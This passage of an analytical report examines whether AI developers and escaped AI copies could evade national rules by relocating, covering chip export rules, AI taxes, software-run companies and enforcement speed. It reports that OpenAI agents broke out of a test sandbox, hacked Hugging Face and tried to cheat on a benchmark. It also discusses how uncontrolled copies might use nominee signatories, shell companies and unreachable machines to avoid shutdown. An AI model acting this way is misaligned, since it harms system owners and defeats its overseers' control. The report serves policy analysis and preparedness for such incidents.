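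Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, a score based on how fast chips calculate and the bit length of the numbers they process. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years for the training run described earlier, but they could hold 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model, each serving many users at once. The limit therefore restricts training much more than running models on a small scale.

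A Chinese company might try to rent just under the limit from each of several data centres, so the rule counts data centres as a single system if they are networked to share work and copy data. A developer could still run separate groups of copies in unconnected data centres, and the Bureau has not yet had to decide how loose the links must be for data centres to count separately. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues in public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

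The United States claims authority over the chips because of where the technology came from. It treats them as subject to American export law even after they are sold, and even if the data centre is in Malaysia and has a Malaysian owner. It can block the owner from getting newer chips, which seriously threatens a rental business whose customers want the latest ones. An owner that doesn't plan to buy more has less to lose, just as Bank of Kunlun had less to lose once it had no dollar business left.

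The Bureau also threatens host countries whose governments tolerate evasion. The United States may restrict imports from those countries or require more licences for chips going there. Malaysia might gain from renting to Chinese developers, but it would risk its trade with the United States and its supply of chips for everyone else.

The first reported effect came within days, when Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. This is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources. The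 cancelled deal is firmer evidence that the rule changed a company's plans, but it does not show whether Moonshot will find the chips elsewhere.

Other companies may find it easier to keep renting. Chinese social media and shopping companies can still use foreign chips for recommendations, and many of those chips can also run language models. A data centre operator would have to check what these tenants were doing with the machines as well as who they were.

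### China's draft controls and open weights

China has proposed limits on moving the models themselves. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could still reach a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

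If the draft becomes law, a Chinese developer that wants to run a restricted model on a large cluster of American chips in Malaysia could need permission from China to export the model and from the United States to use the chips. The Biden administration created a US export control on model weights in January 2025, but the government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. For now, American export policy relies on controlling chips, the part of an AI system that is hardest to move.

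Neither approach does much about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Once a developer has published a model, nobody needs to relocate it, because a company in Brazil, for example, can download the weights and run them on machines it already has. A government can order the developer to delete its file, but that doesn't remove the copies other people have saved.

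Publishing the weights gives Chinese developers another way to reach foreign users. The US rule covers computing supplied "to or for" Chinese companies. A Singaporean company that runs a published Kimi model for its own customers, on its own chips, is probably not supplying Moonshot with anything. Moonshot would lose the income from those customers and still lack chips to train its next model, but its current model would be available abroad without a rental deal.

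Each company that runs a published model is still responsible for it in its own country, but regulators may have to deal with thousands of such companies instead of one developer. *Beyond Training* also finds that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove safeguards built into the weights. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's power to close an account, can still work after fine-tuning.

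### Would AI taxes push computing abroad?

Governments have begun to consider taxing AI, partly to make up for the income tax they would lose if it replaced workers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to "shop" for the lowest rate and move computing offshore. They report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. That tax may offer an early test of whether companies move in response.

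A modest electricity tax would give companies little reason to move their AI workloads. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts all year uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost its owner about $175 a year. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the tax would add about 3% to its annual cost of $6,000. Few companies would abandon a working data centre over that. The tax could matter more when a company is choosing where to build, especially if a neighbouring state has no such tax.

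Whether relocation defeats the tax depends on what the tax is for. If Virginia wants to protect residents from higher electricity bills, it partly succeeds when a data centre moves to Canada. If it wants money to retrain people who have lost their jobs, it fails, because the centre no longer pays the tax but its customers may still be replacing workers in Virginia.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax based on where the customer is. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under a 10% token tax, a company that bills a user in Greece $1 would owe Greece 10 cents, whether the model ran in Athens or Abu Dhabi. As with digital services taxes, the company could not reduce the tax by moving its machines.

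Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leading AI companies might relocate to countries with lower taxes, and they cite evidence that tax rates affect where inventors and innovative firms settle. This is a better argument against taxes on profits or salaries than against a token tax, because a company that moved its headquarters to Dubai would still owe token tax on its Greek sales. The United States could also threaten countries that adopt the tax with tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

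Collecting the tax may be a bigger problem. Cloud companies would have to check how many tokens an AI company had billed, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this without access to the model's inner workings. Greece would also have little power to make a data centre in Abu Dhabi cooperate. A high token tax would encourage large users to run open-weight models on their own servers, since they would then buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these users, which would require more cooperation than governments have shown so far.

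### Safety rules and relocation

Rules on how companies build AI are easier to avoid by moving than rules on what they sell. Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an early example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and offered a service for searching them in Europe as well. European copyright law might have forbidden the scanning, but it did not apply to scanning done in America. An AI developer could similarly train a model where copyright law is permissive and sell access to it elsewhere.

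Lancieri and colleagues think companies rarely move their operations to escape a country's rule while still serving that country, even when their products are digital. One reason is that companies expect governments to respond by extending the rule to conduct abroad, as the United States did with cloud data and has now done with rented chips. Some companies leave the market instead, as Google and Meta left China.

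Nobody has yet measured how many AI companies have moved because of a safety rule, so the claim that strict rules will drive developers away remains a prediction. Their response would probably depend on how much the rule restricts them. A developer that had to test its models and report the results could usually afford to comply to keep its customers. If its home country forbade it to train its next model, it would have a far stronger reason to move, much like the Chinese developers that could not buy chips. It would then need tens of thousands of linked accelerators in a country willing to host the training, and its home government could press chip suppliers and cloud companies to refuse to supply it.

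## Could uncontrolled AI copies use the routes that firms use?

A developer that moves abroad is still a company, so it can rent machines, open a bank account and sue a supplier. An uncontrolled copy has no legal standing, so it could do these things only through a company or a person. Some law professors argue that software can already run a company with no human member, and that this would be hard to ban because jurisdictions compete for company registrations. Even so, the copy would need people's help at several points, and few states would gain by protecting it. In 2026 AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments, but as of October none was known to have escaped permanently.

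Each part of a firm's offshore route has at best a partial substitute:

| What a firm uses | What the firm gains | What an uncontrolled copy could have |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | It can own, owe and sue in its own name | Control of a company, perhaps |
| Property | Courts return what others steal | Passwords to crypto-assets, with no court to protect them |
| Contracts | Suppliers must deliver what they promised | Deals that last while both sides choose to perform |
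| Bank accounts | It can pay suppliers and collect from customers | Crypto-assets, or an account that a person opened |
| Advisers | They draft documents, sign forms and serve as directors | Its own drafting, but people to sign and hold office |
| A haven state | It gets legal protection in return for fees or tax | Neglect or quiet tolerance |

An uncontrolled AI copy needs chips to run, so moving a trademark to Bermuda, as a firm might, would not help it. A trillion-parameter model running on 16 H100s, rented at $2.50 an hour each, would cost about $350,000 a year. A small open-weight model that fits on one chip would cost about $22,000. Someone has to pay that bill every month, and a large cloud company will also ask who the customer is. A registered company with a bank account would solve both problems.

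### Companies run by software

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give a program the rights of a company without changing any law. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, builds on the idea. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can decide by agreement how to run it:

1. A person forms an LLC.
2. The agreement commits the company to do whatever the program decides.
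3. The person leaves, and the company then has no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the program can in effect use the company's rights. LoPucki lists rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. The program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire because "it can be granted by anyone who already has it", so on his view only the first company needs a human founder.

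Other types of company are less flexible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite a Delaware law that requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be natural persons. But LoPucki argues that software could lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries.

This argument depends on a reading of statutes that a court might reject. Some LLC laws dissolve a company that has no members for too long. Bayern's method also begins with a person who wants to set a program free. An AI copy that had escaped from its developer would have to find a willing person or trick someone into helping, and the police could then question that person.

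LoPucki expects software-run companies to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison a program and it has no fear of capture. When he wrote in 2018, there was little evidence that software could make enough money to support itself. He cited programs that beat people at chess and Go, but those programs couldn't do business tasks such as negotiating a lease. Today's agents can do far more of the work of running a business, so this part of his argument is now stronger.

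### Competition between registries

American states earn fees by registering companies, and a company can choose its state and later move to another. If Delaware demanded proof that a human controlled every company, founders who disliked the rule could register in Nevada. Ordinary businesses might follow them to avoid the paperwork, and Delaware would lose the fees. LoPucki predicts a race "to no meaningful regulation at all" and thinks it is virtually impossible for any one government to stop software from controlling companies. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because most states were registering companies without asking who controlled them.

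The record of multinationals suggests that he is too pessimistic. A government can decide for itself what legal effect to give a foreign registration, so it does not have to reform every registry. The United States was ready to tax Pfizer's planned Irish parent as American, even though it would have been registered in Ireland. Germany could similarly require its banks and cloud companies to refuse any customer that cannot name a human in control. A company registered in Nevada or Panama with no such person could then not rent chips in Frankfurt, which would make a lax registration much less useful.

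Rules on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, already come close to this. Banks in most countries must identify these owners. If nobody holds a large enough stake to count, under international standards banks should instead record a senior manager, who must also be human. A bank would have nobody to record for a company with no members and no human manager.

The United States has been less consistent. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners were. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, including the LLCs that Bayern had in mind. Banks and other suppliers are now left to do most of the checking.

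A more serious weakness is that the person named on the form may not control the company. Offshore firms have long paid nominee directors to sign documents for hidden owners. A copy could hire a nominee by email, and the nominee might never learn that the client was software. An official who checked the company would find a real person with a valid passport.

But a government can also put pressure on a nominee. The police can question the nominee, who can then close the bank account and stop paying for the machines. Copies that depended on that account would stop running unless they had another way to pay. A copy that did more of its business through human helpers would give a government more people to pressure.

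The identity checks for renting cloud computing, which models could not reliably pass in February, still seem to be a real obstacle. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, wrote in September that these checks and the difficulty of staying in operation were still the main reasons no leading model could copy itself unaided from start to finish. The article is a personal newsletter, not a test of any model, so it adds only a little support. A company with a hired signatory is an obvious way around such checks, and a model that failed them alone might pass with a person's help.

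### Registered companies for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose legalising companies run by AI systems and tying each one to a human owner. They imagine a family whose AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent approved the connection or whom it was working for.

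Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every official act would need a secure digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. For example, it might let one agent spend $500 on data but not sign a lease. If an A-corp caused harm, investigators would use the certificate to find its owner.

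The proposal is also meant to influence the agents directly. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so a court that fined an A-corp would leave its agents with fewer resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to respond by supervising other agents carefully, and badly run A-corps to go out of business.

They doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they also discuss legal mandates. If the law let cloud companies rent chips only to registered companies and identified people, an unregistered copy would have trouble buying computing power. It would have to steal access, find a supplier that ignored the rule or persuade a registered customer to rent machines for it.

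This proposal and LoPucki's warning both start from the fact that an AI system can hold property and make contracts through a company. LoPucki fears that the company will hide the software behind it, while Arbel and colleagues want the company to reveal a human owner. But if that owner is only a nominee, or dies without an heir, an A-corp becomes the kind of company LoPucki fears, but with an official certificate. A registry would therefore have to keep checking that each owner still existed and had some control, and cancel the certificate if not.

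Registries could also compete for A-corps. A small country might sell certificates after few checks, as Liberia registers foreign ships. Cloud companies would then need to know which countries' certificates to trust, and governments might have to publish a list, as the FATF does for banks. Fines would also do little to a copy running on stolen computing, because it would have no registered assets to lose.

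### Would a state shelter uncontrolled copies?

Uncontrolled copies that made money could in principle pay a haven state fees and taxes, as foreign firms do. But a haven can also enforce its rules on firms. Guernsey, for example, can fine a bank that breaks the island's rules or prosecute its directors. It would have no such power over copies that nobody could direct, and they might attack local computers as readily as foreign ones.

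A country that hosted uncontrolled copies would also risk its legitimate business, as banks do when they serve Iran. If an island earned $400 million a year from data centres that depend on American chips, a 5% yearly chance of losing that business would cancel out $20 million a year in income from hosting the copies. A country already under heavy sanctions would have less reason to refuse them.

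A hostile government might take in copies for other reasons, such as to use them against a rival or to study a leading model that it could not build itself. If it succeeded in directing them, they would be operated copies, and other countries could hold that government responsible. If it failed, it would face the same risks from them as everyone else. The more plausible danger is that a government takes in copies that it mistakenly believes it can control.

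Cybercrime is a closer comparison for uncontrolled AI copies than tax havens. Russia has long tolerated gangs that break into foreign companies' computers and demand ransoms, provided they leave Russian targets alone. These gangs have no legal protection, so they cannot sue a partner who cheats them, and they hide their identities because the authorities could stop tolerating them at any time. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested members of one such gang, REvil, at the request of the United States.

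A government risks little by tolerating copies in this way, because it can deny knowing anything. A state that would never license uncontrolled copies might still ignore a rival's request to search a data centre. But the copies would be less secure than hacking gangs. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, so a hacker in Moscow has some protection from American courts even after police identify him. A copy has no citizenship, so the host government could have its server switched off and it would have no right to object.

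The most likely host for uncontrolled copies may be a country that is unaware of them because they run on a private server its police have not found. A firm can operate openly in a haven because the haven's law protects it, but an uncontrolled copy would have to stay hidden even in its host country. Hiding would make it harder for the copy to advertise, keep customers or rent a large number of chips.

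### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

AI copies would have to escape the company that runs them before they could use any of these routes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined part of the question of whether they could escape at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI.

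METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assesses whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and concludes that they plausibly could have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. So a company that looked hard for these deployments could probably have shut them down.

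This was the most direct outside look at the question up to then, because METR tested models that the public could not use. But the companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. They could redact private information and withdraw without an announcement. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

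The findings also go out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In October it published a narrower follow-up, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so it does not update the findings for all four companies.

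### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, showing how such a deployment might begin. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, get online and enter other companies' systems.

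The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents searched Hugging Face and an application on the cloud platform Modal because they thought the answers might be there. Most already had a correct answer but wrongly believed the test would not accept it.

This incident is some evidence on whether uncontrolled copies would shop for jurisdictions. The agents chose their targets by what the machines might contain, and OpenAI gives no sign that any country's laws affected the choice. They also didn't form a company or open a bank account, because they used other people's machines without permission. But one incident in a hacking test can't show what copies trying to survive for years would do. Over that time, stolen access might work less well than a paid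 account, since the machines' owners can cut it off once they discover the theft.

Agents first got online without authorisation on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity within days. The managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp what it meant, and they cleaned up the affected system and let the tests resume. A security alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first connection, led to a wider investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

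OpenAI then stopped the test runs and isolated the model's weights. This is consistent with METR's finding, since the agents made a lot of progress before anyone understood what they were doing but did not survive a determined response. This account is OpenAI's description of its own failure, but METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation the same day.

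After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Breaking out and full escape

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to distinguish events that people often confuse. Breaking into someone else's system and breaking out of a restricted environment have both happened. He classes full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

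The important difference for jurisdiction is who can switch the copies off. Agents that break out may do damage in several countries while still running on their developer's computers, as OpenAI's did, and the developer can stop them there. After a full escape, copies would run on machines the developer could not reach, and isolating the original weights would not stop them. The same is true of open-weight models from the start, and OpenAI expects some of those to soon match the abilities of the models in the incident.

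Some people think talk of escape distracts from the companies' responsibility. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to the phrase "going rogue" for models that went well beyond limits that somebody should have set. The objection is fair for the July incident, because OpenAI chose the test, reduced the safeguards and ran the machines.

The legal response has treated OpenAI as the operator of the agents. On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California under the state's law on unauthorised computer access (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group is not asking for damages. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day,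 Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

Liability of this kind gives a developer a strong reason to prevent an escape. It could also compensate victims afterwards, if the developer had enough money and someone could trace the copies back to it. A court order, by contrast, works only if the defendant is able to obey it. An order against OpenAI could stop agents on its own machines, but not copies that it no longer controlled.

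## Can enforcement keep up when relocation takes minutes?

If AI copies escaped from their developer, someone would have to find them and switch them off before they spread. A company can send a large model's weights abroad in minutes. Governments and companies have acted within days when they already had the power to act and knew their target, though even then they often cannot reach everything they are after. Governments are much slower when they first have to agree on a rule, which took most of the 12 years between the G20's first statement on profit shifting and a minimum tax.

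### Years to agree on a rule

| Problem | Starting point | Working remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversions without a real merger | 1983, first known inversion | 2004, section 7874 | 21 |
| The Double Irish | 1997, US check-the-box rules | 2020, Ireland's deadline for existing companies | 23 |
| Secret foreign accounts | 2009, UBS settlement and G20 threats | 2018, most countries exchange data | 9 |
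| Low-taxed multinational profits | 2012, G20 statement | 2024, minimum tax begins | 12 |

The totals depend on when the count starts. Inversions became common only around 2000, and Congress acted about four years later. Swiss bank secrecy lasted 84 years, counting from the 1934 law.

Governments took nine years to agree on the minimum tax and three more to bring it in. By contrast, the US Treasury already had the power under section 7874 to change how it counted a merged company's shares, and Pfizer abandoned its merger two days after the Treasury used that power.

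Some laws take years to start working. FATCA, for example, produced no data until five years after Congress passed it. A law requiring cloud companies to identify their customers could also be slow, because the companies would first have to build systems to verify identities. It would be little help in an emergency that began before those systems were ready.

### Days to use an existing power

| Action | Time taken | Preparation | Result |
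|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze of Russia's central bank reserves, 2022 | 4 days from the invasion of Ukraine | Months of planning, and older sanctions laws | About half the reserves frozen |
| Police takedown of the Emotet network, 2021 | A few days | More than two years of investigation | Criminals rebuilt it within ten months |
| Amazon's suspension of Parler, 2021 | A little over a day from final notice | Contract terms and weeks of complaints | Parler found another host in five weeks |
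| Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, 2025 | 4 days from EU sanctions | Existing checks for sanctioned customers | Microsoft restored service eight days later |

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday, 24 February 2022. That Saturday the United States, Britain, Canada and the EU's main powers announced they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves. The American and EU orders took effect on Monday. US officials said they hurried to act before American markets opened because the central bank was trying to move its money.

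They could act over a weekend because they had been discussing sanctions since Russian troops began gathering near Ukraine months earlier. The US government relied on an executive order from 2021 and the EU amended a regulation from 2014. Much of the money was also in one place, Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. But Russia had also spent years preparing by replacing dollars with yuan and with gold that it stored at home, and the allies could not freeze either.

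Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other harmful software. German police began investigating it in August 2018, and in January 2021 police from eight countries took over several hundred servers that controlled it. The infected computers then connected to police servers, which police later used to send them a file that removed the Emotet software. By November 2021 criminals had rebuilt the network, using computers they had already infected with another program.

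Uncontrolled AI copies might have no central servers for the police to take over. Conficker, a self-copying program that appeared in 2008, is a closer comparison in this respect. Security companies blocked most of the internet addresses its makers could use to send it instructions, but it kept spreading by itself, and Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers in late 2011. But Conficker could run on almost any old office computer, while a large AI model needs accelerators.

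Cloud companies can act fastest because their contracts let them suspend a customer without going to court. Amazon dropped Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, days after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It had been complaining to Parler about violent posts for several weeks.

Fast action can also be wrong, or at least hard to defend. Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, but India and the United States had not. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued in Delhi. A cloud company that suspended an AI developer by mistake could disrupt hospitals and banks that use the developer's models, so it would need a quick way to reverse the decision.

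### When a late response is good enough

A government does not have to act as fast as a company can move its copies. One court order to the company can cover its copies wherever they run, and the government can punish the company years later, as the United States did with BNP Paribas. The prospect of a late penalty can deter a company that expects to still be in business by then.

The delay matters if the company can do serious damage in the meantime. A fine can take back profits, as it did from Binance, more easily than it can undo an attack on a power grid. Governments therefore need emergency powers over copies run by companies mainly for the most dangerous uses.

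If no one controls the AI copies, a government has no company to order or fine. To stop the copies, someone has to remove them from each machine, or cut off the machine's power or network connection, faster than they spread.

### How fast could uncontrolled copies spread?

In a 2026 test by Palisade Research, a US organisation that studies AI risks, a model copied itself across machines in four countries within hours, according to Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. The researchers had told it to do so and had put security flaws in the target computers. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that well-monitored networks would be harder targets and that a large model's files are big enough for their movement to look suspicious.

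The objection about weak targets is fair, but AI agents have also broken into real systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI has said that another system was entered in June 2026, when one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Neither incident is known to have left a lasting copy of a model on someone else's machines. So there is evidence that models can copy themselves to weak machines and that they can break into better-protected ones, but little public evidence of a model doing both without help.

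### An illustrative model of growth and removal

A simple model with invented numbers shows why speed alone may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 uncontrolled copies, each on its own machine. Every day each copy starts one more, and then the authorities remove 90% of the copies on machines they can reach.

If they can reach every machine, they win quickly. On the first day the copies double to 2,000 and the authorities cut them to 200. Two days later only eight are left. If *g* is the daily growth rate and *r* the share removed each day, the number of copies falls whenever

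(1 + *g*) × (1 − *r*) < 1.

Here the result is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the number falls by 80% a day.

Now suppose that 5% of the machines are beyond reach, perhaps because they are hidden or in a country that refuses to help. Fifty of the original copies are on such machines, and so is one in every 20 new copies. In the last column of the table, the copies can use at most 400 unreachable machines.

| Day | All machines within reach | 5% beyond reach | 5% beyond reach, limited to 400 machines |
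|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 290 | 290 |
| 3 | 8 | 143 | 143 |
| 10 | 0 | 199 | 199 |
| 30 | 0 | 587 | 447 |
| 60 | 0 | 2,970 | 447 |

The authorities remove 1,710 of 2,000 copies on the first day, and fewer than 150 are left after three days. But most of those are on machines the authorities cannot reach, and the total starts to rise again. It eventually grows by 5.6% a day, doubling about every 13 days.

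Removing copies faster would barely help. Even if the authorities removed every reachable copy every day, the number of unreachable copies would still grow by 5% a day. Reducing the unreachable share from 5% to 1% would help much more, slowing growth to about 1.1% a day even at the original removal rate. In this model, persuading one more country to cooperate can help more than speeding up the police in countries that already cooperate.

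A shortage of machines limits the number of copies. In the last column, the copies fill all 400 unreachable machines by day 25. The total then settles at 447, because those copies keep starting new ones on reachable machines and the authorities keep removing them. At the rental prices given earlier, 400 copies of a trillion-parameter model would need 6,400 H100s, costing about $140 million a year, whereas 400 copies of a small model could run on 400 chips for about $9 million. A shortage of chips would therefore limit the most capable models most, unless developers found ways to run them on less hardware.

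The model may understate the difficulty of enforcement because it places copies on machines at random. Copies could favour machines beyond the authorities' reach, as some depositors in 2009 moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. But those machines may not stay out of reach permanently, as the model assumes, since police may find a hidden server and a reluctant government may change its mind. Owners would also slow the copies' growth by fixing the security flaws that had let them in.

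The model also starts when the authorities begin removing copies, which may be long after the copies begin to spread. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become more than 1,000 in ten days. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's wider investigation began only after 54 days. Noticing the problem earlier could save far more time than speeding up the response.

### Plans for a loss of control

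*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers had not agreed on the best warning signs either. The study recommends that they adopt a shared definition and criteria for detection. It also recommends that governments track computing resources and consider making developers report incidents, and that developers practise their emergency procedures and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

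A more detailed plan comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, who separates accidents from cases where an AI system actively resists control. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. For this he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. Against a system that resists, officials would take increasingly drastic steps:

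1. Isolate particular systems, or at most a single data centre.
2. Shut down larger computing clusters or whole cloud regions, and restrict networks.
3. Shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity.

The last step could endanger billions of people by disrupting medical care and supplies of food and water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for a threat to humanity's control over its future. He argues that each level of response should be used only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the response would. Stockpiles and backup systems would reduce the harm from a shutdown, which would make leaders more willing to order one in time.

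He also wants officials to keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. In the model, for example, if the authorities stopped removing copies on day 60, the 447 survivors could start to spread across reachable machines again. The best time to act would be just after an escape, when the system still depends on a few machines that people can identify.

Gruetzemacher believes that governments and companies could install circuit breakers now without much political difficulty. That seems plausible for a switch that stops one company's agents, but less so for one that shuts down a cloud region, where a false alarm would cut off thousands of unrelated customers. He acknowledges that his plan leaves out how countries would coordinate, and says that no country could manage a widely spread incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their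 sovereignty.

### The US–China incident channel

Cooperation between the United States and China would make the biggest difference, because China has the largest block of computing that American orders cannot reach. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

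Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China alert channel would give prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's AI models. He did not say when it would open, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). By 17 November, neither government had announced who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support alone "produces a channel rather than a process". Each country also needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

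Even a basic channel between the American and Chinese governments could save time, since neither needs a treaty to switch off machines on its own territory. If American officials named a data centre near Shanghai, Chinese police might be able to act the same day. But the warning would reveal what American investigators knew and how they had found out, and Chinese officials might suspect a trick. The two governments would have to agree in advance what evidence to share, because arguing about it during an incident could take longer than the shutdown.

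### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would have four aims, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
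- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are broad principles, and the announcement does not specify who could order a shutdown or how quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

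The government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A separate cybersecurity bill could take effect sooner because it doesn't depend on other countries. It would bring data centres under Britain's cybersecurity rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

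| Preparation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sanctions, police powers and cloud companies' right to suspend customers | In use |
| US–China talks on AI | Agreed in May 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026, with no start date announced by mid-November |
| Britain's 24-hour reporting rule for cyberattacks | In a bill that has not yet become law |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed, with no agreed text |
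| RAND's recommendations and Gruetzemacher's plan | Proposals by researchers |

Judging by the G20's record, the Compact could take anywhere from a few years to more than a decade to have an effect. The minimum tax took 12 years, but countries began exchanging bank data only four years after the G20 endorsed the idea, partly because banks already had to collect similar information for FATCA. The Compact would probably work sooner if it also built on existing checks, such as those American cloud companies make for sanctioned customers.
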